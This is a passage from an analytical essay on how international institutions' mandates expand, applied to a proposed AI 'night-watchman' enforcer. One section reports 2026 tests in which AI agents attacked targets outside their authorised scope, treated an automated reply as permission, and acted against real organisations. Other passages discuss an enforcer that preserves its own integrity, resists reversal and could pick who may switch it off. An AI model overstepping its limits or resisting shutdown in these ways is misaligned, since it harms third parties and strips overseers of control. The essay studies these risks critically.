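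The choice of procedure decided the result because a single vote against an amendment defeats it, whereas an ordinary decision passes if two-thirds of the members voting support it. Supporters made an implied powers argument, relying on a clause that requires the conference to promote the treaty's "object and purpose".

That November, China and Russia proposed a working group to review how the OPCW would carry out the decision, but members rejected the proposal by 82 votes to 30. The investigators started work in June 2019 and published their fifth report in January 2026, on an attack at Kafr Zeita in 2016 (OPCW (2026)). In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any member. They restored the rights in July 2026, after Bashar al-Assad's government had fallen and its successor had opened undeclared weapons sites to inspectors (Associated Press'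 *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026)). The new government has also given the OPCW access to records and witnesses, and in October the OPCW's head said that it was still identifying those responsible for past attacks (ABC Color's *Siria y la OPAQ trabajan en una hoja de ruta* (2026)).

In November 2026, after laboratories confirmed tear gas in samples from a trench in Ukraine, 34 countries and the EU called for the OPCW to use its power to identify perpetrators there too (Reuters' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*). The 2018 decision already allows this if Ukraine asks.

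On the four-question test, this is probably legitimate adaptation. The members voted in public, the purpose stayed the same, and a later conference could withdraw the power. But Assad's Syria could not refuse it, as a country could refuse the IAEA's Additional Protocol.

### A closed contract

A founding agreement that names one task makes expansion easier to oppose, because anyone who wants to add a new field has to ask for a new mandate. The Universal Postal Union is the best example. Twenty-two countries founded it in 1874 so that a letter stamped in one country would reach an address in another without a separate treaty for every pair of countries. It soon added money orders and parcels, and later electronic services and postal banking, but it has remained a postal organization for 150 years.

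Mandates restricted to a fixed subject do more to keep an institution on that subject than to limit what it does there. The OPCW's treaty covers only chemical weapons, and the organisation has stuck to them, but it has gone from testing soil for traces of these weapons to accusing governments of using them.

Lenz and colleagues' statistics on founding contracts also provide little evidence about depth. Lenz (2023) found that the EU most strongly influenced how much authority other regional organisations delegate where their contracts were open-ended. A closed contract may therefore help keep an organisation from copying others as well as from expanding on its own initiative.

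It may also make rival governments more willing to sign. In *Democracy, Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations*, Tallberg and Vikberg (2025) followed 40 organisations from 1950 to 2019. A more democratic membership tended to go with more majority voting and more access for outside groups in general-purpose organisations, but made no difference in task-specific ones. Tallberg and Vikberg argue that autocrats worry less about losing control of an organisation if its contract stops it from expanding into human rights or elections.

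### A measurable object

If outsiders can measure what an institution is supposed to control, they should notice when it starts doing something else. A currency board is about the most extreme example. Suppose the law fixes the local peso at one US dollar. The board issues 100 pesos only when someone hands over $100, and returns the dollars when someone brings the pesos back. It sets no interest rate and can't print money for the government. The law therefore fixes the board's means as well as its goal, which an inflation target doesn't do. Anyone can check the board's work by comparing the dollars it holds with the pesos it has issued.

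Estonia's currency board operated from 1992 until the country adopted the euro in 2011, and it never grew into an ordinary central bank. Hong Kong has had a currency board since 1983. In August 1998, when speculators were betting against Hong Kong's currency and stock market, the authorities used about US$15 billion from the fund that backs the currency to buy shares in the city's largest companies. Within two weeks they had become one of the biggest shareholders in the city without breaking the exchange-rate rule.

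The intervention worked, and the authorities later sold most of the shares. Still, measuring whether an institution is doing its job doesn't show what else it is doing, which has to be measured separately.

### An exclusive-purpose clause

The IAEA's safeguards agreements limit inspections to one purpose. Germany's law on motorway tolls for lorries has a stricter clause, which lets officials use the toll data only for the toll and expressly forbids handing the data over or seizing it under any other law.

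Between 2008 and 2013 a lorry driver fired hundreds of shots at other vehicles on German motorways. The toll system might have shown which lorries had passed the site of each shooting, but this clause barred the police from using it. They put up their own number-plate readers instead and arrested him in June 2013. The toll system stayed narrow, although the police ended up collecting similar data themselves.

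The World Bank's founding agreement has a similarly firm-sounding clause, which forbids interference in members' politics and says that "only economic considerations shall be relevant" to the Bank's decisions. In 1990 the Bank's chief lawyer advised that staff could consider how a country was governed if this directly affected its economy. By 1996 the Bank's president, James Wolfensohn, was promising to fight the "cancer of corruption". The advice was sensible, because corruption does hurt economies, but it stretched the clause much as "macrocritical" stretched the IMF's mandate.

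The German toll-data clause held because it specifies the forbidden act. A police officer who asks for toll data is plainly asking for something illegal, whereas a Bank economist who writes about judges can defend the work by saying that courts matter for investment. India's ban on sharing fingerprints and iris scans has worked for the same reason as the German clause.

### Outside control of money and staff

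An institution can't do much new work if someone else sets its budget and hires its people. In 1996 the US Congress cut $2.6 million from the budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the amount it had been spending on gun injury research. Congress also barred the agency from using certain funds to "advocate or promote gun control". Although this restriction didn't forbid research, the CDC's managers took it as a warning and funded very little gun injury research until Congress provided new money in December 2019.

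Opponents of the OPCW's new task tried the same method and failed. The draft budget for 2019 included money for the task. McLeish's *Chemical weapons* records that the Executive Council voted 27 to 5 in favour, with 8 abstentions. That was one vote short of two-thirds of its 41 members. The full conference, which usually passed budgets by consensus (Reuters, 2018), then had to vote, and it approved the budget by 99 votes to 27.

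Congress could cut off money for the CDC's gun research because it was the agency's only funder, whereas Russia was one of 193 member states funding the OPCW. Russia has since lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, and it failed again to win one in November 2026, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*. Budget control lets the majority of an institution's funders stop what they dislike, but it does little for a minority that fears what the majority wants.

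### Separating information from force

The Gestapo could both spy on people and arrest them. In April 1949 the Allied military governors let West Germany set up a domestic intelligence agency on condition that it had no police powers. The agency still can't arrest anyone, and it may not ask the police to do anything it has no power to do itself. The theory is that widespread surveillance is less dangerous if the agency doing it can't act against people, and that the police, who can, should need firmer grounds before they watch anyone.

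That part of the separation has lasted for more than seventy years, but the police and intelligence agencies have come to share a good deal more information. In 1994 parliament extended the foreign intelligence service's bulk monitoring of international communications from the danger of military attack to terrorism, arms proliferation and drug smuggling, among other things. It also let the service pass some of the results to the police. A 2006 law set up a counter-terrorism database that both police and intelligence agencies could search.

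A rule about who may arrest people is easy to enforce because arrests are visible, but it is much harder to enforce a rule about who may have certain information, as the spread of Medicaid records in the United States also showed.

### Expiry dates and courts

An expiry date on a body doesn't limit its task unless the people who control that date also control every other body that could take on the task. The joint UN–OPCW body in Syria closed on its expiry date because the Security Council didn't renew its mandate. Seven months later, a permanent organisation took on its task under a decision with no expiry date. The deadline on American phone-record collection worked better because the task ended along with the power.

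Courts can stop an institution that has gone too far, if someone can bring a case and the judges are willing to look closely. Germany's Constitutional Court has ruled twice on the counter-terrorism database. In 2013 it held that intelligence agencies could share data for police action only in exceptional cases, but it accepted the database's basic structure. In 2020 it struck down a provision that let the agencies mine the data for new connections, but the database survived. The court slowed the database's growth and set conditions on it, much as the EU's judges did with tobacco advertising.

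No court ruled on the OPCW's decision. The treaty lets the organisation's governing bodies ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion if the UN General Assembly authorises it, but the majority that had just won the vote had no reason to do so.

### Rival bodies

An institution is less likely to take on a new task if another organisation already does it or could easily start. One example is Intelsat, which the United States and its allies created in 1964 to run a single global system of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and the system reached every inhabited region by 1969. The paper proposes Intelsat as a model for an international project to build AGI.

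When ships also needed satellite links, governments set up a separate organisation, Inmarsat, in 1979. The Soviet Union had a large merchant fleet and didn't belong to Intelsat, so a new body suited more countries. Private companies also wanted part of the business. *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit?* describes how applications from five of them led the United States to reconsider its support for a single system. By the 1990s Intelsat was losing telephone traffic to fibre-optic cables, and in 2001 its members transferred the satellites to a private company. The amended treaty, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization*, gives growing competition as the reason.

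ITSO, a small intergovernmental body with 149 member states and little money, still exists to check that the company keeps serving poor and remote countries. Even a body that has lost most of its work may seek more. ITSO's *DG Contribution on WG Recommendations* (2026) lists a recommendation that it consider "a broader vision statement" on its future, if enough funding is available.

A rival body keeps a task away from an institution only while the rival can do the work. In the Syrian case, the rival was the Security Council. Russia objected that assigning blame was the Council's job, but it weakened this objection by blocking the Council from doing so.

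### Design, weakness or lack of demand?

Suppose the guard has never searched anyone's bag. That is a reason to copy his contract only if its rules kept him from searching. He may instead have been too frail to stop anybody, or no resident may ever have wanted a bag searched.

We can tell whether design kept an institution narrow only if somebody powerful wanted it to do more and it was able to. The German toll data case meets both conditions, since the police had an obvious need for the data and the system already existed. The CDC's gun research nearly meets them, because its scientists had the skills and many people wanted the results, but those people didn't control Congress.

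The Postal Union is weaker evidence that design keeps mandates narrow. Its members have fought over it, and in 2019 the United States nearly left because it thought the rates for small parcels from China were too low, but that dispute was about post. No great power has ever needed the Postal Union for a task such as disarmament, so its long record mostly shows what happens when there is little demand for a wider mandate. Intelsat's members had such demands but took them elsewhere. ITSO is a weak institution. The OPCW's mandate was very narrow in 2016, but chiefly because another body was naming the attackers. Within a year of that body closing, the OPCW's mandate grew.

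An enforcer able to stop wars would be powerful, and many people would want to use it for other purposes. The relevant cases are therefore those in which real demand for a broader mandate tested an institution's design, and there are few of them.

### When a narrow mandate does harm

Several of the features that resist expansion have also blocked badly needed changes. Argentina ended hyperinflation by adopting a currency board in 1991. When a recession began in 1998, the government couldn't devalue the peso or print money to rescue banks, and the law offered no orderly way out. The government bent the rules during 2001 and abandoned the fixed rate in January 2002, after a run on the banks, deadly riots and a default on its debt. Although Argentina's board had always been looser than a textbook one and government borrowing was also to blame, the collapse illustrates how a rule that can't be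 adjusted may hold until it fails completely.

Separating police from intelligence agencies did harm in Germany too. A neo-Nazi group, the National Socialist Underground, murdered ten people between 2000 and 2007 while police and intelligence agencies held information that they failed to put together. Later inquiries found many other failings, including investigators' prejudice against the victims' families, so the legal separation explains only part of what went wrong. In the United States, the CDC's long avoidance of gun research left lawmakers with less evidence about a leading cause of death.

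The OPCW has a more promising way to keep its rules up to date. Its treaty bans any toxic chemical used as a weapon, but routine declarations and inspections depend on lists of particular chemicals. After someone used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding that family of chemicals to the lists, and members agreed in November 2019. They could use a simpler procedure reserved for technical changes, while amendments to the organisation's powers still needed a vote with no member against.

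The designers of an enforcer could copy this by making it fairly easy to add a new weapon to a list and very hard to add a new power. Someone would still have to judge which changes were technical. As the 2018 vote shows, a hard amendment procedure gives little protection if an ordinary majority can get the same result by calling it a decision.

The ratings in the table are judgements, and the cases are not a random sample. Most rows are based on so few cases that one more could change the rating.

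| Feature | Where it held | Where the mandate still grew | Strength of evidence | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed contract | Universal Postal Union | OPCW | Fairly good for scope, poor for depth | Two datasets, of 41 and 76 organisations, which overlap |
| Measurable object | Estonia's currency board | Hong Kong's share purchases | Weak | About four |
| Exclusive-purpose clause | German toll data | World Bank | Moderate if the clause names forbidden acts, weak otherwise | About six |
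| Outside control of money and staff | CDC gun research | OPCW | Moderate, but protects only those who control the money | One study of 17 cases, and two others |
| Separating information from force | German intelligence agency's lack of arrest powers | German data-sharing | Moderate for powers, weak for information | Mainly one country |
| Sunset clause | US phone records | Attribution in Syria | Weak unless people know about abuses | About six |
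| Independent court | German ruling on data mining, 2020 | German ruling on the database, 2013 | Moderate for slowing growth, weak for stopping it | About ten rulings |
| Rival bodies | Intelsat | OPCW | Weak, and depends on a rival that works | About three |

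## Which causes of expansion would carry over to an AI enforcer?

An AI enforcer would need a human organisation to run its data centres, test its updates, read its reports and tell it what the founding states had agreed. Suppose the residents replace their guard with a robot that a security company programs and repairs. The robot wouldn't seek promotion, but the company would like a bigger contract, and the residents might still want help with their parking disputes.

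Whether a cause of mandate expansion would carry over to an AI enforcer depends on where the cause comes from. Replacing human enforcers with an AI removes the humans' own ambitions, but people will still learn to evade the new enforcer, which will create pressure to expand its mandate.

### Careers and budgets

Ambition among staff is the cause most likely to weaken. Niskanen's officials wanted promotions and prestige, but nobody has a reason to build an AI system that wants either. But the motive could survive in the organisation that maintains the system. Its managers would know what else the enforcer could do and could suggest new uses to whichever government seemed interested. The managers Liu interviewed did something similar when they tried to guess what their organisation's most powerful member would want next.

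An AI system could also seek resources without being vain. Bostrom and others have argued that more computing power, information and influence would help with almost any goal. An enforcer trained to prevent engineered plagues would do its job better with sensors in more laboratories, so it might press for them, as a dedicated human expert would.

One reader of *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* worried instead that a model trained to be a good night watchman would pick up other values too, so governments couldn't trust it to be politically neutral. The reader inferred this from *emergent misalignment*, the finding that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it malicious on unrelated subjects. The reader's conclusion goes well beyond what the experiments found, but they do give some reason to doubt that training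 for a narrow job produces a system with narrow aims.

Losing human staff would also remove a restraint on expansion. Halfdan Mahler warned governments not to push the WHO outside its field, and Edward Snowden told the public about the phone records programme. Bullock and colleagues note that human officials bring certain motives and loyalties to their work, and that it is unclear whether AI agents can reliably reproduce them.

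### Demands from powerful principals

Principals would still press an AI enforcer to take on new work, probably harder than they press human institutions. The United States gave the IOM new work because the organisation was already good at moving people. An enforcer that could find a hidden weapons laboratory would also be good at finding tax evaders and dissidents. If it simply obeyed instructions, a government that wanted to use it that way wouldn't have to win over reluctant officials.

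Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a small example of principals changing an institution's remit. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains that AISI tests advanced AI models but doesn't approve or ban them. Rishi Sunak's government announced it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, to find out what new models could do before companies released them.

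In February 2025 the next government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name. It added a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The minister, Peter Kyle, nevertheless said the institute's work "won't change", according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

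The institute's work has grown again since then. In October 2026, after AI agents had broken into several organisations' systems during tests, ministers asked it to help develop ways to respond to and contain such incidents (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). At the end of November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered its expertise to other countries and said it would publish details of new international standards (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

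These changes were legitimate adaptation, because ministers were entitled to make them and announced them openly. Staff may have suggested some, but the changes didn't depend on staff ambition. The growth was mostly in scope rather than power. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that a critic at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, complained that the October plans contained "no new regulatory power".

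A government other than its principal also influenced the institute. The White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had completed a review. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that the institute was testing the latest models again by 12 October. An enforcer that relied on one country's chips or software would be open to the same kind of pressure, regardless of its treaty's terms.

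### Vague terms

Vague wording in a mandate would affect an AI system as well as a human official. One reader of the night-watchman post asked what the system should do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people. Somebody would have to decide whether that counted as an invasion, and a more intelligent system wouldn't settle what the founders had agreed.

An AI system could at least apply one interpretation of its mandate consistently, but it might also be very good at connecting that mandate to other subjects. IMF staff needed several steps to connect gender to economic stability. A superintelligent system told to prevent catastrophes could probably make a plausible argument that a bad harvest or a disputed election would lead to one. The argument might even be correct, which would make it harder for the founders to object.

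### Crises, adapting targets and cheap new uses

Crises arise from outside events and from how governments react to them, so an AI enforcer would face them too. An AI system needn't panic, and its designers could write emergency procedures in advance. But it could also act before the governments overseeing it had time to meet. A quarter of the organisations that Debre and Dijkstra studied did something new within four months of COVID-19's arrival. If an AI enforcer could do the same in four minutes, governments would have to decide whether to approve the action after it had happened.

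Targets that adapt would push an enforcer towards greater depth. Iraq put part of its secret enrichment programme in buildings that inspectors didn't visit, and inspectors then asked for access to more places. Bullock and colleagues expect AI to produce a "legibility arms race", in which governments use it to see more of what people do while people use it to hide. The enforcer might then need more intrusive searches just to stay as effective. This pressure comes from the task, so even an enforcer with no ambition would face it.

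New uses would also be cheaper. Suppose the residents have €1,000 a month to pay someone to watch security footage. At €20 an hour, that buys 50 hours. If an AI model does it for two cents an hour, the same money buys 50,000 hours, enough to watch 69 cameras around the clock. If they had bought the system for the bicycle room, watching every corridor too would cost almost nothing extra.

Bullock and colleagues expect cheaper monitoring to make enforcement both stricter and more comprehensive. Their example is the American recall of Tesla's self-driving software in 2022 because it let cars roll slowly through stop signs. Human drivers often do this at empty junctions, where police officers can choose to ignore it. Once software makes the decision, regulators can see every case. Enforcement became much more thorough without any change in the traffic law. Bullock and colleagues think automatic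 enforcement may also help by exposing badly written laws and pushing legislators to fix them.

### Precedent and blocked reversal

Precedent might influence an AI enforcer's own decisions less than it influences a human institution's. Judges treated the Security Council's past decisions as evidence of its powers, but designers could tell an AI system never to treat its own past actions this way and could keep records of them out of its training. If designers trained each new version on the last one's decisions, though, exceptions could become ordinary behaviour without anyone citing them. Governments would also still cite precedents that suited them.

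Whether an expansion can be reversed depends mainly on the principals' voting rules. A single state that likes an expansion can protect it if the others need its consent to undo it. AI could make reversal even harder. The members of the World Trade Organization eventually stopped its appeal judges by leaving posts empty, but this wouldn't work on an AI enforcer that maintained itself, because it would have no posts to fill.

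### The case for a steadier enforcer

An AI system could be better than any human institution at keeping to its original goals. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made the best-known case for this in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022). Officials retire and their successors read the same treaty differently, whereas a digital system doesn't have to be replaced. Engineers can also copy it exactly and check the copies against each other.

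An AI enforcer's original goals could be preserved much more reliably than any human institution can preserve its founders' intentions, because engineers could store several copies and repair damaged ones every year to match the majority. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of damage in any year, the chance that three or more of five copies are damaged in the same year is about one in 100,000. For eight or more of fifteen copies, it is below one in a trillion. These figures assume that copies are damaged independently, which wouldn't be true if someone attacked them all at once.

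Founding states could also examine how engineers trained the system, which they can't do with an official's upbringing. They could agree on the training material, watch the process and run thousands of tests before giving the system any power.

An AI enforcer might also carry out its mandate more impartially. A reader of the night-watchman post pointed out that an AI system might use its surveillance only for the purpose it was built for. That would prevent abuses like the FBI's searches for campaign donors. The same reader doubted that impartial judgement would help as much, because powerful states have rarely deferred to impartial human judges even when they could find them.

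An AI enforcer could also refuse its principals. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes AI agents that generally obey their users but refuse orders to break certain laws. *Treaty-Following AI* (2025) extends the idea to international agreements. Such a system might have rejected the address requests that the American tax authority accepted even though their address fields contained meaningless numbers. If powerful principals are the main source of expansion, as Liu's evidence suggests, the ability to refuse them may be the biggest improvement AI offers.

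### What a fixed goal leaves open

Copying an instruction exactly also preserves anything vague in it. If the residents tell the robot to "keep the bicycles safe", fifteen perfect copies will preserve those words for centuries without settling whether the robot may search bags. The Security Council's powers have grown a great deal since 1945, even though the words "threat to the peace" have not changed.

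The enforcer would also have to judge how its goals apply to things its founders never imagined. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention the extreme safeguard of preventing any reasoning that might plausibly change the system's values, even if that halted progress in philosophy. An enforcer under that rule might stay faithful to its goals but fail to recognise a new kind of weapon. If it could think freely about what its goals meant, it might recognise the weapon but also find new work for itself.

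Whatever goals present-day models have are spread through billions of numbers, along with everything else they have learned. Engineers therefore can't lock the goals separately, and teaching a model about new technology may also change its aims. Engineers could keep a copy of the old version and compare its answers with the new one's, but only on questions they thought to ask. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability are trying to read a model's aims directly from its internal workings, but Bullock and colleagues describe this work as still at an early stage, especially for larger models.

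A law-following system would need a way to decide what the law means. If it used the ordinary rules for interpreting treaties, it would have to consider how the parties had applied the treaty since adopting it, so powerful states could gradually change its mandate by applying the treaty differently. If it ignored that practice, it would hold its members to a reading even if none of them still accepted it.

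A perfectly stable mandate can also preserve a mistake. New Zealand gave its central bank an employment goal and removed it within five years, whereas Argentina kept its fixed exchange rate until the arrangement collapsed. Forethought lists AI-enforced institutions among developments that could have extremely persistent effects, though it isn't confident that anyone will build them. Founders who aren't sure they have written the mandate correctly should want later generations to be able to change it, but any way of changing it could also be used to expand it.

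### Agents that exceeded their authorised scope

These arguments mostly assume that engineers can get an AI system to respect written limits. Tests in 2026 showed that they can't yet do this reliably. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with its usual safeguards against cyber-attacks switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed an attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2 per cent of runs. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent, and GPT-5.5 never did.

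AISI then told the model in its instructions that it could attack only the local systems on a list. Astra still occasionally attacked other targets. It often asked for permission first, which the earlier models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Similarly, a guard who texted the residents, got an automatic reply and started searching bags could say he had asked, but no resident would have approved the search.

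In July, before these simulations, AISI ran a cyber exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for most of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest.

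The instructions were partly to blame. AISI had named the networks that the agents could attack and had given them internet access, but OpenAI notes that AISI hadn't explicitly told them how they could and couldn't use that access. SecurityBrief UK reported AISI's explanation that the agent had persistently pursued the objective it was given. It had used unauthorised means to pursue the same goal. Central banks expanded in a similar way when they bought bonds to meet an unchanged inflation target, though they argued openly that their mandates allowed it.

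More encouragingly, OpenAI found that Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol and received about half as many warnings for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks. AISI's and OpenAI's results could both be right, because AISI counted completed attacks in one demanding scenario and OpenAI counted warnings across its staff's ordinary work. A more capable model might overstep less often but succeed more often when it does.

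Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* describes four earlier cases in which its models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had connected them to the real internet, so they were acting at least partly on false information. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million records of other runs that an automated scan had flagged, and found no other cases as serious.

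OpenAI suspended the launch of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, out of concern that its safeguards might not be enough to prevent such behaviour, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter protections against dangerous cyber requests, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

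These tests are good evidence that a written limit doesn't reliably restrain a capable agent when crossing it would help with the task. They are much weaker evidence about whether a mandate would widen over decades, because each run was a short exercise with no treaty, no rival governments and no series of precedents. AISI also warned that Astra might have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. The night-watchman proposal assumes that engineers will have largely solved alignment before anyone builds the enforcer. The tests suggest that they haven't done so yet, but can't show what would happen if they had.

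### Verdicts by cause

The judgments below assume that the AI enforcer mostly does what its designers intended. If it didn't, the enforcer itself would be another cause of expansion, one with no close equivalent in the historical cases.

| Cause | Depends mainly on | Verdict for an AI enforcer | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careers and budgets | Human staff | Weakens | The system needs no promotion, but the organisation that maintains it may still want more work |
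| Demands from powerful principals | Principals | Strengthens, unless the system can refuse them | A more capable enforcer is useful for more things |
| Vague terms | The wording of the mandate | Persists | Exact copying preserves vague words too |
| Crises | Events and principals | Persists, and may strengthen | The system could act before governments can meet |
| Targets that adapt | The task | Strengthens | Rule-breakers can use AI to hide |
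| Low cost of new uses | The technology | Strengthens | Extra monitoring costs almost nothing |
| Precedent | Principals and interpreters | May weaken inside the system, persists outside it | Designers can exclude past actions, but governments will still cite them |
| Blocked reversal | Principals' voting rules | Persists, and strengthens if the system maintains itself | Members could no longer stop it by withholding staff or money |

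## How would a written proposal for an AI enforcer fare against this record?

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* was written at the end of a week off from a day job in AI alignment, so it would be unfair to read it like a finished treaty. But it does list seven duties for the system, of which keeping the peace is only the first, and it specifies who would settle unclear cases and how governments could change the rules.

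| Duty | How measurable it is | Closest historical case |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace | Good for invasions, poor for "peace" in general | The Security Council's "threat to the peace" |
| Observe the world with minimal intrusion | Poor, because the other duties decide how much is needed | Phone records "relevant" to terrorism |
| Prevent competing superintelligences | Fair, because big training runs need many chips | The IAEA's search for undeclared material |
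| Preserve its own integrity | Good for attempts to shut it down | UN sanctions with no end date |
| Stop premature claims to space | Good for launches, poor for "premature" | The IMF's unsettled time horizon for climate |
| Prevent other kinds of lock-in | Very poor | "Threat to the peace", as in Rhodesia and Haiti |
| Prevent underhanded negotiation | Very poor | "Threat to the peace" |

The post gives an invasion, a genocide and a terrorist releasing a virus as examples of breaking the peace. These are fairly clear, but a genocide can happen entirely inside one country. One reader asked whether the system would intervene if a government started killing a regional minority and the minority tried to secede. Another doubted that any major nation would give up invasion as a last resort. The author concedes that the founders might have to exempt a Chinese invasion of Taiwan to get China to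 sign.

The surveillance duty has no limit of its own. The system may watch as closely as keeping the peace requires, so a wider reading of "peace" also justifies more surveillance. The author thinks that troop movements would be easy to spot and bioterrorism only "a little trickier". That seems optimistic, because a virus takes up much less space than an army and is easier to hide.

To prevent rivals, the system would either stop a dangerous training run or audit the resulting AI to make sure it wouldn't do anything the night watchman would want to prevent. It would also keep improving itself so that it could safely allow others to build stronger AI. It would therefore both set and enforce the limit on what others could build. Treaties run by humans also have trouble setting this limit. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, defines a superintelligence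 by what it could plan and do, which is hard to measure before one exists. A ban on large training runs is easier to check. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) proposes one but acknowledges that inspectors would struggle to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

For space, the author imagines that in 1700 England gave the other major powers parts of Canada in exchange for the whole Milky Way outside the Earth. Nobody today should honour that deal, because the signatories couldn't speak for later generations and didn't know what they were trading. The author hasn't worked out when claims would stop being premature. One reader thought the duty was unnecessary, since most of the world ignored the Treaty of Tordesillas, in which Spain and Portugal divided up newly discovered lands. That is a good point about claims on paper, but a spacecraft that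 has already reached another star would be harder to ignore.

"Lock-in" is the vaguest term on the list. The post's only example is an authoritarian government that uses AI to entrench itself, which many people would be glad to see stopped. But constitutions, thirty-year debts and treaties without an exit clause also lock things in to some degree. The Security Council took 28 years to go from sanctions on Rhodesia to authorising force to restore a president in Haiti, whereas a duty to prevent lock-in would put each country's form of government within the enforcer's mandate from the first day.

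The example of an "underhanded" tactic is an American threat to publish drawings of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal. A reader objected that most negotiation is underhanded in some sense, because each side uses whatever leverage it has. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) lists some good test cases, which are threats that other countries could make to get the United States to join such a project, such as withholding chip-making machines or closing their markets to American AI. Someone would have to decide which of these were extortion and which were ordinary trade policy, and would gain a say in many trade disputes.

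Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), a later version of the idea, has an even longer list. It would put an enforcer on every spacecraft that leaves the solar system, to protect property rights and to stop colonists from destroying the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale. The enforcer could also uphold contracts and "maybe" collect taxes, and voters could add new prohibitions. Forethought calls this a lock-in event and would probably oppose it without strong guarantees that the enforcer would stick to its narrow code. Even a short prohibition can need a lot of interpretation. A comment on *AI 2040 Plan A*, a related scenario, quotes a prediction from its space supplement that the exact bounds of torture and slavery might need "non-trivial reflection by advanced ASI".

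### Who would settle unclear cases?

The night-watchman post suggests three ways to settle them. A panel of humans, AIs or humans with AI advisers could rule on them, as courts do with statutes. The system could instead simulate a particular panel and follow the agreement it predicts the panel would reach. Or it could work out a fair bargain between the world powers, in proportion to their power, though the author admits this would need a better specification.

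Governments could read a real panel's rulings and replace its members. But they would have to agree on appointments, and a single country can stop a court by blocking them, as the United States did at the World Trade Organization. A simulated panel would never have a vacancy, but the enforcer would then be working out the limits of its own powers. Governments could check some of the panel's answers by asking the people it simulated the same questions while those people were still alive.

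The power-weighted bargain has a more serious fault, which the three states from the earlier voting example can illustrate. Their ideal breadths for the enforcer's work are 2, 5 and 8. As a rough stand-in for a bargain, take the average of those numbers, weighted by each state's share of world power:

| | Share of A (ideal 2) | Share of B (ideal 5) | Share of C (ideal 8) | Resulting breadth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
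| At the founding | 50% | 30% | 20% | 4.1 |
| Thirty years later | 20% | 30% | 50% | 5.9 |

The enforcer's work has grown by almost half only because State C has become stronger, and nobody has voted on anything or changed their mind. Liu found that human organisations follow their most powerful member's priorities, and this rule would write that tendency into the enforcer's instructions.

### Amendment by consensus

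Changing the system's duties or retiring it would take a consensus of the major powers, so a single power could keep a wider reading of the mandate in place, as in the voting example. If the system decided that hacking a bank breached the peace and began policing hackers, one power that liked the new policy could stop the others from reversing it or retiring the system.

One reader pointed out that any talks about ending the arrangement would depend on what each side could do if the talks failed. Today the last resort is war, but the night watchman would have ruled that out. Powers that wanted to end the arrangement would therefore have less leverage over a power that was happy to continue it.

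The proposal argues against naming the United States or China in the amendment rule, since neither may be important in a century, and compares naming them to a treaty that still gave the Vatican significant power. The worry is reasonable, but if the rule names no countries, someone has to decide which states count as major powers. That job could easily fall to the enforcer, which would then be choosing the governments that could switch it off.

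### What the proposal gets right

The major powers would agree on a written specification before anyone built the system, and they could verify that engineers had trained the system on that specification and hadn't hidden a back door. No government has ever had such assurance about a new head of the IMF. The author isn't sure that full transparency is realistic, but thinks it's "not crazy" to hope for something about half as good. The founders could also settle foreseeable disputes in the specification itself.

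Another good idea is to have one AI system decide what to do, a second check that the action is within the mandate, and a third carry it out. The Security Council has no such check, since no court reviews its decisions before they take effect. The check would be weaker if all three systems learned the same vague specification from the same engineers, because they might then misread it in the same way. The post also considers separate systems for separate threats, which would be closer to a closed contract, and a version that relies on diplomacy instead of force. Diplomacy alone wouldn't stop a determined invader, but mission creep would do much less harm in that version.

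Finally, the proposal presents the system as transitional and includes a plan for retiring it, which few of the institutions considered here had. Governments could replace the night watchman with a world government if they formed one without coercion.

Some readers still thought the idea was too dangerous. One said a global body with a monopoly on violence was alarmingly close to global authoritarianism, and preferred several night watchmen with separate territories, so that people could move between them. Another couldn't see how a system could be in charge of the world "but also really chill". By contrast, a third reader argued that anyone able to build an aligned superintelligence might do better to give it the goal of maximising human flourishing. A mandate that broad would avoid mission creep only because it would already cover almost everything.

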